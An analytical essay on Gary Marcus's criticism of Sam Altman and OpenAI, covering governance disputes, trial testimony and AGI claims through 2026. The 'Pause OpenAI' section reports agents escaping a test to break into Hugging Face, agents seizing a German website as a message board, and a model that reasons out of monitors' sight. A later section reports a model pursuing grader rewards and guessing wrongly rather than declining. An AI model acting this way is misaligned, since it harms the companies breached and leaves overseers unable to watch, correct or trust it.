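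Five employees who worked on safety, including Sutskever, had also left recently, apparently because they thought the company was not taking safety seriously. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI, but Kahn reported in *Fortune* that it had never delivered it.

In a podcast interview at the end of the month, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and had several times given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund. Taylor responded to the interview by citing WilmerHale's finding that the decision to fire Altman had not been about safety. That finding does not address Toner's complaint that Altman had misinformed the board.

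Marcus concluded that the public should take everything OpenAI said "with a grain of salt." His post cites strong evidence, including the exit agreements and the undelivered computing power, alongside weaker evidence, including an awkward interview that Murati gave about training data and the company's use of a voice like Scarlett Johansson's. The last two may be good reasons to dislike OpenAI, but they are not evidence that Altman deceived his board. Marcus took what he considered the most important lesson from an article in *The Economist* by Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had lost the board fight. They argued that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure from profit incentives, which was close to what Marcus had argued on 19 November.

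### Restructuring, and the evidence of 2026

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a large shareholding. Altman has defended the for-profit structure as the only way to pay for the computing power OpenAI needed, and said he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion from donors for a nonprofit.

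The foundation formally controls the company, but no conflict like the one in 2023 has tested that control. Molo pointed out in court that Altman is chief executive of both, and asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman said. The board can still dismiss him. Zico Kolter, the director responsible for AI safety, testified that nobody had interfered with his work.

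Far more evidence about Altman's character appeared in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on more than 100 interviews, as well as internal memos and messages. Some of the memos came from Sutskever and from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* noted that there was no single "smoking gun."

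In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus said the article vindicated concerns "first raised here," meaning in his newsletter. The old board has a better claim to have raised them first, but Marcus was right that the investigation made a much stronger case than he had.

Witnesses later repeated much of this under oath. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Toner said the board had acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not because of any one incident (Click2Houston, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." McCauley described a toxic culture of lying.

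Murati gave the most specific testimony. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, which was not true. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

Altman disputed the accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, and he blamed the crisis on misunderstandings. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal." He doubted that concerns about his candor fully explained it, and pointed out that the next morning the directors had asked him to come back. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), when he was asked if he always told the truth, he said he was sure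 there had been times in his life when he did not. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright with me" and that he had found nothing that warranted dismissal.

None of the main accusers is neutral. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all voted to fire Altman, and Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies of their own. Still, Sutskever publicly regretted the firing in 2023 and had less reason than the others to defend it. Four people who had worked closely with Altman in different roles made much the same complaint under oath, so he probably did mislead colleagues. Their testimony is much better evidence than Marcus had in 2023. Any particular lie, such as the one Murati described, is harder to establish because the evidence is largely one person's memory of a conversation.

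Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. OpenAI and Altman won because of the time limit, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had been dishonest.

Altman's investments have drawn attention in Washington. In its letter of 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee asked for documents about conflicts of interest at OpenAI. It cited reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company into which he had put $375 million of his own money. The deal would have multiplied Helion's valuation more than sixfold. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that six Republican state attorneys general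 also urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and withdrawn from decisions where appropriate. The committee's letter opened an inquiry and is not a finding against him, but Helion raises the same question as Rain, with about ten times as much money at stake.

### "Pause OpenAI, now"

On 4 September 2026 Marcus called on the government to stop OpenAI's work, at least for a while. He thought OpenAI was neither trustworthy nor responsible enough to look after the technology it was building, though he was not worried that AGI was imminent. Marcus (2026) gave four reasons in *Pause OpenAI, now*.

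Marcus's first reason was that Altman could not be trusted. His second was OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Marcus said OpenAI's own data showed that monitoring had become less effective, particularly for destructive actions, and that the company had released the model anyway. His third reason was an essay in which Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI employee, seemed to ask the public to accept that rogue AI was here to stay.

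The fourth reason prompted the post. That summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The journalist Shakeel Hashim had since drawn attention to another incident, in which agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had reportedly known about it for weeks and kept quiet.

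Only the first of these is directly about Altman. Achiam had left the company, and his essay is poor evidence of what its management believes. The release of Astra is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI chose to release it after measuring the drawback. If Hashim's account is right, the silence about the German website most resembles the old board's complaint, because the company did not tell people about a danger they needed to know about. But it does not show who decided to say nothing.

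Some evidence points the other way. Marcus granted that the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing with some safeguards switched off. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models afterwards. Two days after Marcus's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He wanted the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. His essay shows that OpenAI was not hiding every danger, but it also supports Marcus's view that the danger is serious.

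Marcus suggested modeling the pause on receivership, in which an outsider runs a troubled company until it has fixed its main problems. He would not trust OpenAI again until it had replaced Altman and Brockman, and he asked Congress to investigate. Receivers usually take over companies close to bankruptcy, and Marcus did not say who could run an AI laboratory or what test would end the pause. In 2023 he had wanted a safety case for each product, which is a clearer standard than trust in the company's leaders.

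Marcus soon widened his criticism from OpenAI to all the leading laboratories. On 9 September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) accused them of taking irreversible risks without public consent. A week later, in *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he had "zero confidence" that Altman would do the right thing for humanity, and that this was why the country needed federal rules. He recalled that when a reporter asked Altman three years earlier why people should trust him, Altman answered, "You shouldn't." The case for federal rules does not depend on Altman being dishonest, because an honest chief executive who is short of money and afraid of falling behind might also release a model too early.

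## What counts as hype: AGI claims and GPT-5

Altman has promised AGI more often than anything else, and that promise is the hardest to check because he and Marcus define the term differently.

### What each man means by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Hanna and Bender (2025) complain in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of the term mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it. OpenAI's definition is at least demanding, since a lot of paid work is physical and "autonomous" excludes a tool that needs constant supervision. But it doesn't specify whether "most" means most jobs or most wages, or who would measure it.

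Altman has used the term AGI more loosely over time. In January 2025 he wrote about AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" without explaining the traditional understanding. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that by the late summer of 2026 he was telling a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and more or less an irrelevant marketing term. A few days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman, now the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The term no longer triggered a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as it once had, and Brockman now called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's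 AGI Eras Tour*), which nobody can test.

Marcus put his version into a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which the two men published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. An ordinary adult might manage four of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two others, writing legal briefs with no invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need an expert. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Judges whom both men accept will decide, allowing roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

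Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, but the difference is weaker evidence of his confidence than it would be in an ordinary bet. Both men promised to give their money to charity whoever wins, so the loser only loses the choice of charity. An early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

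A system that ran offices, factories and delivery vans better than people do, without supervision, would easily meet the charter's definition. But if its novels and screenplays were only competent and it never discovered anything important, it would fail three of the ten tasks, and Marcus would win the bet. Marcus could also lose to a system that didn't meet the charter's definition, because the two men left physical work out of the bet.

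People use "AGI" to mean both breadth and level of ability, which is part of the trouble. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that AGI had therefore arrived with those early models. That definition would mean Altman's promise has already been met, though it is still open under Marcus's.

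### "Cut your expectations 100x"

A week after Marcus and Brundage published their bet, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Two weeks later he complained on X that the hype there was out of control. He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and told people to "cut your expectations 100x".

The two statements are compatible, since knowing how to build something is different from having built it. But when a firm says it is confident it knows how to build something, it normally means that only time and money stand in the way, so readers could reasonably expect it soon. Altman gave no date for AGI and named no result that would show he had been wrong. His correction was honest about the next month but useless for anything later, because he told readers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100 without having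 given them a number to start from.

Altman went further on 10 June 2025, writing in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Within hours Marcus posted a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Elizabeth Holmes. Her blood-testing company, Theranos, collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about what its technology could do. Marcus accused Altman of "doubling down on bigger and bigger promises" and asked whether Holmes had done the same.

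Wilkins recounts in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Altman answered he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". Altman cited hundreds of millions of happy users, the fifth biggest website in the world and people who called ChatGPT the biggest change ever to their productivity, and added, "We deliver, he keeps ordering us off his lawn." Marcus replied that he would be "singing OpenAI's praises" if not for the hype, much of it "fanned by you", about what the technology could do today and in the near future. He thought this hype was harming the world.

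The comparison with Holmes was unfair. Theranos sold unreliable blood tests, and patients had no easy way to find out, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT for free and see what it did. Making a rash forecast about future technology is also different from lying about what an existing product can do.

But Altman's reply did not address the forecast. A program doesn't need to be superintelligent for hundreds of millions of people to use it to draft emails and explain homework. His figures show that people found the product useful enough to come back to, which counts against a different claim Marcus had made. In July 2024, Marcus wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he allowed that it would not disappear completely. It was still growing eleven months later.

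### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman called it a "significant step" towards AGI in a briefing that Fortune (2025) reported. On the livestream he said GPT-3 had been like a high school student and GPT-4o perhaps like a college student, while GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Beforehand he had posted a picture of the Death Star from a *Star Wars* film, apparently to suggest the model's power. (The rebels blow it up, as Marcus enjoyed pointing out.)

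The launch went badly. At least two charts on the livestream had bars that did not match their numbers. GPT-5 was several models behind a router that decided how much computing to use on each question. Altman said a fault in the router made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on the first day. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour.

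That weekend, Marcus collected the complaints, which vary a lot in value, in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. The charts show only that somebody at OpenAI was careless. About 3,000 people petitioned to get an older model back, but *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that users disliked the new model's colder manner, which has little to do with intelligence. Marcus also mocked GPT-5's pictures for getting the parts of a bicycle wrong. Some readers objected that GPT-5 was passing image requests to an older model, in which case the example tests the wrong system.

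Chess is a better example. Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus relies on for chess, found that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules. Anyone with a doctorate can learn how a bishop moves in five minutes and remember it. So the claim that GPT-5 was a "PhD level expert in anything" was false, even if it could answer doctoral questions in many fields.

Marcus ended his post with what he thought was the most important news, a paper by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University. It reported that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training data. The researchers trained models from scratch on letter-string puzzles. One rule replaced each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and a second rule moved the letters to new positions. The models did well on combinations of rules like those in their training data, but badly on new combinations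 or on strings of a different length. Sometimes they wrote out plausible steps and still gave a wrong answer.

Marcus saw this as the weakness he had found in the networks of 1998. He was wrong to write that the team had shown it "even in the latest, greatest models", because they had trained a small model from scratch. The strength of this design is that they knew exactly what the model had seen, but GPT-5 had seen vastly more text and many more kinds of problem. The paper makes it more plausible that large models fail in the same way, but it doesn't show how often they do, or whether enough variety in training makes the failures rare.

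GPT-5's benchmark results were mixed. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. In the designers' trials, at least two people solved each puzzle. GPT-5 solved 9.9%, while Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released a month earlier, solved about 16%. Marcus noted in *GPT-5 hot take* that OpenAI left this comparison out of the livestream. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 scored 65.7% and Grok 4 scored 66.7%, but GPT-5 cost much less to run.

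METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. It estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, compared with about 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April, and about 5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's figure falls to about 25 minutes, which suggests it was still far from an expert who could be left to work alone.

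Marcus wrote that GPT-4 had been a radical advance over GPT-3, while GPT-5 was barely better than the previous month's model. This comparison makes earlier progress look better because GPT-5 followed a string of intermediate models. On METR's measure, GPT-5 improved by half on the latest of OpenAI's intermediate models in under four months. It improved about 25-fold on GPT-4 in 29 months, doubling roughly every six months, so progress on that measure had not leveled off. GPT-5 was disappointing mainly by the standard that Altman had set for it. Marcus's complaint about that hype was fair, but the disappointment is weak evidence that progress was stopping.

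A week after the launch, Altman hosted a dinner for reporters in San Francisco, which Platformer described as damage control. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he said, according to OODA Loop. He added that traffic from developers had doubled in 48 hours. He admitted mistakes in how OpenAI had switched its users over, but not in the promise about experts. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Defends GPT-5*, he later told *Wired* that critics had missed what the model was for and that it was already helping researchers in physics, biology and mathematics, which at the time sounded like an attempt to change the subject.

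### The six claims in late 2026

Altman's defence has held up best in mathematics. AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. Four months later OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow and one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October the company followed with solutions to hundreds of other open questions. De Toffoli and Duede recount this history in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* to argue that a proof nobody understands is hardly a proof. Even if they are right about what mathematics is for, the answers are still correct.

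On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859. He made it with the company's model Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The organization behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed it the next day, reports Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The full argument would run to some 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, a figure that Marcus repeated and that turned out to be a joke.)

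Four days later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. For tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps and the best possible method about n^2.25. When n = 10,000, that is a trillion steps versus a billion, although these formulas ignore constant factors that can cancel the saving at any practical size. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

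In 2023 Marcus attributed GPT-4's successes to a larger store of memorized items. Memorization cannot account for these proofs, since nobody had written them down before and at least one contradicts what the experts believed.

Marcus called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing", but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) he listed reasons not to generalize from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also depended on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else.

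He is right about checking. A system that can try a step, learn at once that it is wrong and try again has an enormous advantage, and few other fields offer it. But the comparison with Deep Blue is poor, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write programs and prose. Human guidance also explains less about a run of hundreds of solutions than about one.

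The first claim of 2022, that scale is not everything, has held up. Size still matters, since OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips, but reasoning training and tools matter too. The results are as uneven as Marcus expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November 2026 version, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

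Marcus's claim about compositionality has fared worst. Each step of a long proof has to fit the ones before it, and a system that routinely muddled such relations could not build one, even with a checker to reject its failures. There is also some evidence from outside mathematics: GPT-6.2 Astra came first in a test where people judge interactive 3D scenes built by models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Marcus could still say that nobody has shown the network learning a fully general rule, as in his algebra example, but that is a much narrower claim than the one he made in 2022.

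Marcus was right about hallucination and factuality. Of the factual questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly at its highest effort setting, it answered 59% wrongly instead of declining to answer. If it got 60 out of 100 questions right, for example, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline about 16. It also had more factual knowledge than any other model in the comparison except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the problem is less a lack of knowledge than a tendency to guess.

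Bluffing may be easier to fix than Marcus thought. In October the same firm had measured a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. A low rate can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Still, the difference shows that developers can choose how often a model guesses, and that OpenAI has chosen poorly.

In August 2025 Marcus asked how AI was going to invent new science when it couldn't even report existing science accurately. It turned out that AI can invent new science, at least where a program checks the work, even though it still misreports existing science.

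Reliability, the fourth claim, remains a problem for the same reason. Mowshowitz also describes Astra pursuing whatever an automatic grader will reward, which might not match what the user intended. A user who knows the subject can work around that, but not one who relies on the model because they lack that knowledge.

Marcus thinks Astra "probably wasn't AGI", and the evidence supports him under the charter's definition, since nobody has shown Astra outperforming people at most paid work. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. AI looks more likely than before to pass Marcus's own test. Translating proofs into a form a computer can check now seems within reach, and the judges might accept the matrix result as a great discovery made with little human help. But Brundage can miss only two tasks,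 so if he loses on the Pulitzer and the Oscar, he needs all the rest, including biographies free of obvious hallucinations.

### Whether tools make a language model neurosymbolic

Marcus answers the charge that language models have proved him wrong by saying that the successful systems are no longer just language models. He made this argument in July 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. Both o3 and Grok 4 do better on hard tests when they can write and run code. The network writes the code and an ordinary program executes it exactly, which is the kind of symbolic work Marcus says networks do badly. The Riemann proof fits his argument even better, because Lean is symbolic AI by any definition.

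Marcus has good reason to remind people that he has long held this position. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many, not abandoned. In July 2024 he praised DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a neural network with the Lean proof assistant.

Critics found Marcus's argument too convenient. One commenter in the discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* wrote that if access to the programming language Python counts as neurosymbolic, then the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022, and Marcus's argument "looks like a surrender". Belle and Marcus themselves speak of the label's "broad church" nature in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, and if almost every working system counts as a success for a theory, the theory has predicted very little.

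The difficult part was finding a route through a problem that had defeated people since 1859, and Claude and Alpöge did that. Lean can reject a bad step but will not find a good route by itself. A network that uses Python does not show that networks need symbols inside them, just as a mathematician who uses a calculator does not show that she has one in her head. Networks have also improved without such help. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom Marcus quotes, saw "a massive jump in opaque reasoning ability" (reasoning the model does not write out) in GPT-6 Astra, and gave hard competition mathematics as his example.

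Marcus wanted more than tools. At the end of his post on GPT-5, he called for neurosymbolic AI "with explicit world models", meaning lasting internal representations of how things are that a system can reason about. A model that runs a Python script and then discards it has no such representation. The laboratories' use of tools therefore supports his advice to combine networks with symbolic programs, but it is little evidence of whether his deeper theory of intelligence is correct.

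### Altman's forecasts

Altman's vaguer statements are no easier to judge now than when he made them. "Close to building digital superintelligence" can be defended indefinitely if "close" is read loosely enough, and Brockman's announcement confirms "we know how to build AGI" only if one accepts Brockman's idea of AGI.

Altman's predictions were more accurate when he gave a date. In "The Gentle Singularity", the essay that prompted the picture of Holmes, he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could figure out novel insights. It did, and the systems went further in mathematics than most people, including Marcus, expected in June 2025. In the next sentence, Altman wrote that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.
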